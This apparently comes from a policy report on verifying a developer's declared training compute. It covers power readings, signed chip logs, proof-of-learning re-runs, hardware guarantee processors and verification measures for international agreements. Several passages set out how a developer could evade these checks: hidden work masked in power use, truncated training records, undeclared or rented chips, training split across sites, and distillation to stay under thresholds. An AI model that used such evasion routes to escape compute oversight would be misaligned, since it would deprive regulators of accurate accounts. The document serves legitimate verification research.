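Generating private training data can add substantially to the total. Suppose D uses a model with 1 trillion weights to generate 50 trillion tokens, then trains M on the best 5 trillion. Generation takes about two operations per weight for each token, or about 10^26 operations in all. The EU guidelines count all of these operations, including those used for the 90% of tokens that D discarded. D could leave them out of a total for Illinois and argue that the act does not mention them.

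Repeated calculations cause a different problem, because the chips perform them even if D doesn't count them. If D recalculated all of its intermediate results to save memory, the chips would perform about eight operations per weight for each token instead of six. An inspector who measured the chips' activity would find a third more operations than D declared, even though D had followed the guidelines.

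D's signed declaration should therefore list what it includes. A signature on the total alone would leave D free to choose a definition later.

### Evidence from chips and power

Outsiders can check the total against several kinds of evidence, listed here from the least revealing to the most.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What D gives away | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The most that those chips could have done | The size of its computing fleet | D may rent other chips or leave some idle |
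| Power use | Whether the chips were busy | When it trains, and roughly on what scale | Energy per operation varies |
| Cloud records | Number of chips and hours of use | Dates and sizes of every run, including failures | Bills do not show utilisation |
| Signed chip logs | What each chip ran, and when | Details of its training method | Depends on secure chips and firmware |
| Re-running parts of training | Whether the recorded training produced the recorded weights | Weights, data and code, to whoever re-runs it | Omits any run that D did not record |

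Purchase records give an upper limit on training compute. At full speed, 50,000 H100s could perform at most 4.3 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 100 days. If D had bought only 10,000 and rented none, it could not have trained M in that time.

Power bills can also reveal an exaggerated claim. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need up to 35 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A site that drew 5 megawatts throughout could not have trained M as D described.

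Power readings are much weaker evidence that D did no more than it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values and where the chip stores the data. An operator could run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, while the metered total remained consistent with the declaration.

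They measured these differences on NVIDIA A100s and expressed the work that could be hidden as a fraction of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a schedule that could hide at least 0.41. At 0.41, D's cluster could hide about 1.75 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a second model as large as M. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the strictest limits applied, the fraction fell to 0.059. On D's cluster that would still be 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold. All of these results assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

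Electrical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. Software then flagged current that differed from those recordings. It caught almost all the hidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it in several ways, and raised few false alarms. However, an operator that secretly trained a model during the original recordings could make the software accept training as normal. The experiment used a small model on one chip, and it did not count operations.

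If D rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many D used and for how long. This is better evidence than D's own spreadsheet, but a cloud company that has invested in D has a reason to help D. A would still need D's logs to find the utilisation.

Signed logs could fill that gap. A chip might sign a running count of its operations or periodic hashes of the weights in its memory. This would extend existing hardware attestations, which already cover the software the chip loads. Kimpson and colleagues caution that such monitoring needs tamper-resistant ways to read the chip and trustworthy firmware, neither of which exists yet.

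### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector can also repeat a sample of the training and check whether it produces the same result. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a three-part system, based on this idea, that would let governments detect large training runs that break agreed rules.

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
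2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

The second part builds on proof of learning, a method from 2021. The developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state, at regular intervals. The inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

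Suppose D divides M's training into 10,000 segments and A picks 20 at random. The whole run took 5 million chip-days, so 20 segments take 10,000 chip-days, and A could repeat them on 1,000 similar chips in about ten days. If D had invented a tenth of the segments to inflate its total, A would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If D had invented only 1% of them, the chance would be 18%.

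A developer trying to stay below a threshold would leave training out of its record. For example, D might begin the record with a half-trained model and present that model's weights as the random starting point. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that could help, in which the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the training software generates its random choices. If D had committed to a seed that fixed M's starting weights, A could regenerate those weights and compare them with the first checkpoint.

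Choi and colleagues also test whether the developer used the data it lists. A model fits data unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. A can look for this pattern at each checkpoint. The six-operation formula uses the number of training tokens, so a false data record could also make the compute total wrong. In their experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning.

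Storage is a practical obstacle. If each checkpoint of M took up 12 terabytes, 10,000 of them would need 120 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking published deep-learning results, reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the training data, the researcher hashes that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random draw then selects the segments a verifier will re-run, and the researcher can delete the checkpoints not needed for them. D could do the same once a day.

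Repeating a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *SciCheck* therefore compares the gap between the original and repeated results with the distance the weights moved during the segment. Someone has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, and a higher limit makes cheating easier to hide.

Other recent systems check training that a customer pays someone else to do. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to its saved states before the protocol selects which intervals to check. *ReplayAudit* (2026) chooses the intervals using monitoring data from a fine-tuning run. These customers generally know what training they ordered, and in *OVIG* the task is public. To use these checks, D would have to show A its secret data, code and weights, or pay for a secure cluster where A could re-run the intervals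 without taking copies.

### The six layers of verification

Re-running training can confirm only the work that D recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates verifying declared work from searching for undeclared work. It draws on 18 expert interviews and identifies six largely independent ways for rival states to check each other.

| Layer | What it assumes | Progress by late 2026 |
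|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips and their suppliers are trustworthy | GPUs can run inside TEEs, but trusted monitoring firmware is missing |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Both sides can vet the devices and analyse the traffic | A schematic design |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | Nobody can tamper with the sensors, and both sides trust the cluster that repeats the work | Small experiments on chips |
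| Whistleblower programmes | Someone knows about the violation and will report it | State laws protect some employees |
| Interviews with staff | Those involved cannot all lie undetected | Outside evaluators have interviewed some developers' staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies can find evidence and others will believe them | Little public information |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks. It does not address undeclared chips.

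Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. But they expect that evading the technical layers will remain possible until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people are available sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. They also point out that confirming a count of operations would not show that the threshold addresses the real risk.

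The people-based layers are the most practical for the hospital, since it cannot install power meters at D's data centre. It can ask whether A interviewed the engineers who ran the training and compared their accounts with the logs.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a security processor, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The processor would sit inside a secure enclosure and produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. For example, it could save snapshots of M's weights during training, and A could check that they matched D's record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the equipment into new chips and retrofitting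 it to existing ones.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the project, sets out what states would have to do before they could rely on the equipment: agree on a trustworthy design, oversee production, register the factories, relevant chips and data centres, and deal with the powerful chips that lack the equipment. Those chips would include D's 50,000 H100s unless someone retrofitted them.

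Rival states could each supply a processor, and the device would shut down if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, but with only 100 compromised, the chance would be under 10%. A hundred chips would not be enough to train a model like M secretly, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model's weights might require compromising only one.

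### The MIRI mechanisms

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could use different verification methods. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They assume that an agreement has strong political support and that well-funded states may try to cheat.

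| Mechanism | Their estimate in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Possible immediately, if states allow access |
| Chips that report their own location | Needs new or added hardware and better protection for the chips' keys |
| Retrofitted guarantee processors | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Limits on data entering and leaving groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
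| Re-running part of the declared work | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |
| Classifying work from power readings | Difficult, but perhaps feasible with temporary access to the code |

The two years have passed, and trusted monitoring firmware is still unavailable. Kimpson's experiment supports the last estimate, because it worked well when the inspector could record permitted work on the operator's own chip. Physical inspection remains the most ready method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines inspectors, power and network measurements, and limits on data transfer. If these measures could not provide enough assurance, the operator would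 have to switch the chips off.

Limits on data transfer work because training moves much more data between machines than answering questions does. Suppose each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but can exchange only 10 megabits a second with machines outside the group. The group could still send or receive roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, but sending one full set of updates for M's trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than 18 days. New training methods could weaken the limit, since compressing the updates a thousandfold would cut this time to under half an hour.

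Scher and Thiergart combine such methods in what they call compute accounting. The operator records what all its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator argues that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. Suppose D has 80,000 chips and A verifies 95% of the work they did over 100 days. The other 5% is 400,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. D could have secretly trained a model above the EU's threshold with that much computation, but not one above the state threshold.

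### Undeclared chips

This calculation includes only the chips A knows about. If a subsidiary of D rented another 30,000 chips and used them to train M further, D's records for the declared chips could pass every check, but the total would still be too low.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and developers can spread training over many buildings. A could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by comparing D's declared fleet with chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' bills. Neither would reveal smuggled chips or chips bought by an affiliate that A didn't know about. A might be able to learn about those only from an employee.

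### Training split between sites

D could also divide M's training between two data centres with 25,000 chips each. An inspector at either site would see about 8.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state threshold, but the laws count all the operations used to train the model. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each could do the same work if the connections between them were good enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

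Machines training the same model must regularly exchange updates, so traffic between sites is one clue that they are training a model together. If the chips saved hashes of the weights at agreed points, matching hashes would be better evidence. The developer's declaration should list every site, with its number of chips and dates of use, so that inspectors can add up the compute used at each one.

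### Computing spent on a parent model

M may have inherited much of its ability from an earlier model. Suppose D trained a parent model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then turned it into M with reinforcement learning that took another 3 × 10^25. Neither stage alone exceeds the state threshold, but Illinois counts both, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 does exceed it. Power and chip records from the second stage would show only a quarter of that total. D should include the hash of the parent's weights in its declaration and keep the parent's training records, so that A can check that M started from those weights and add the two totals.

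The rules are harder to apply when the parent model belongs to another company. The Illinois definition does not expressly say whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original training. In the EU, a company normally takes on a developer's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For M, a third is about 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Companies that build on M therefore have their own reason to want D's figure, although the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for those that cannot find or estimate it.

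If M learned only from the parent's answers and did not start from its weights, much less of the parent's computing counts. The EU guidelines leave out the parent's training but include the computing used to generate answers that are not public. New York has dropped its rule on distilled models, and the Illinois definition does not mention them. D could train a parent with 5 × 10^26 operations, use its answers to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^25, and accurately declare that the smaller model is below the state threshold. That model might still be far more capable than others trained with the same amount of computing. A relying party should ask which models supplied the training data, even if it trusts the count.
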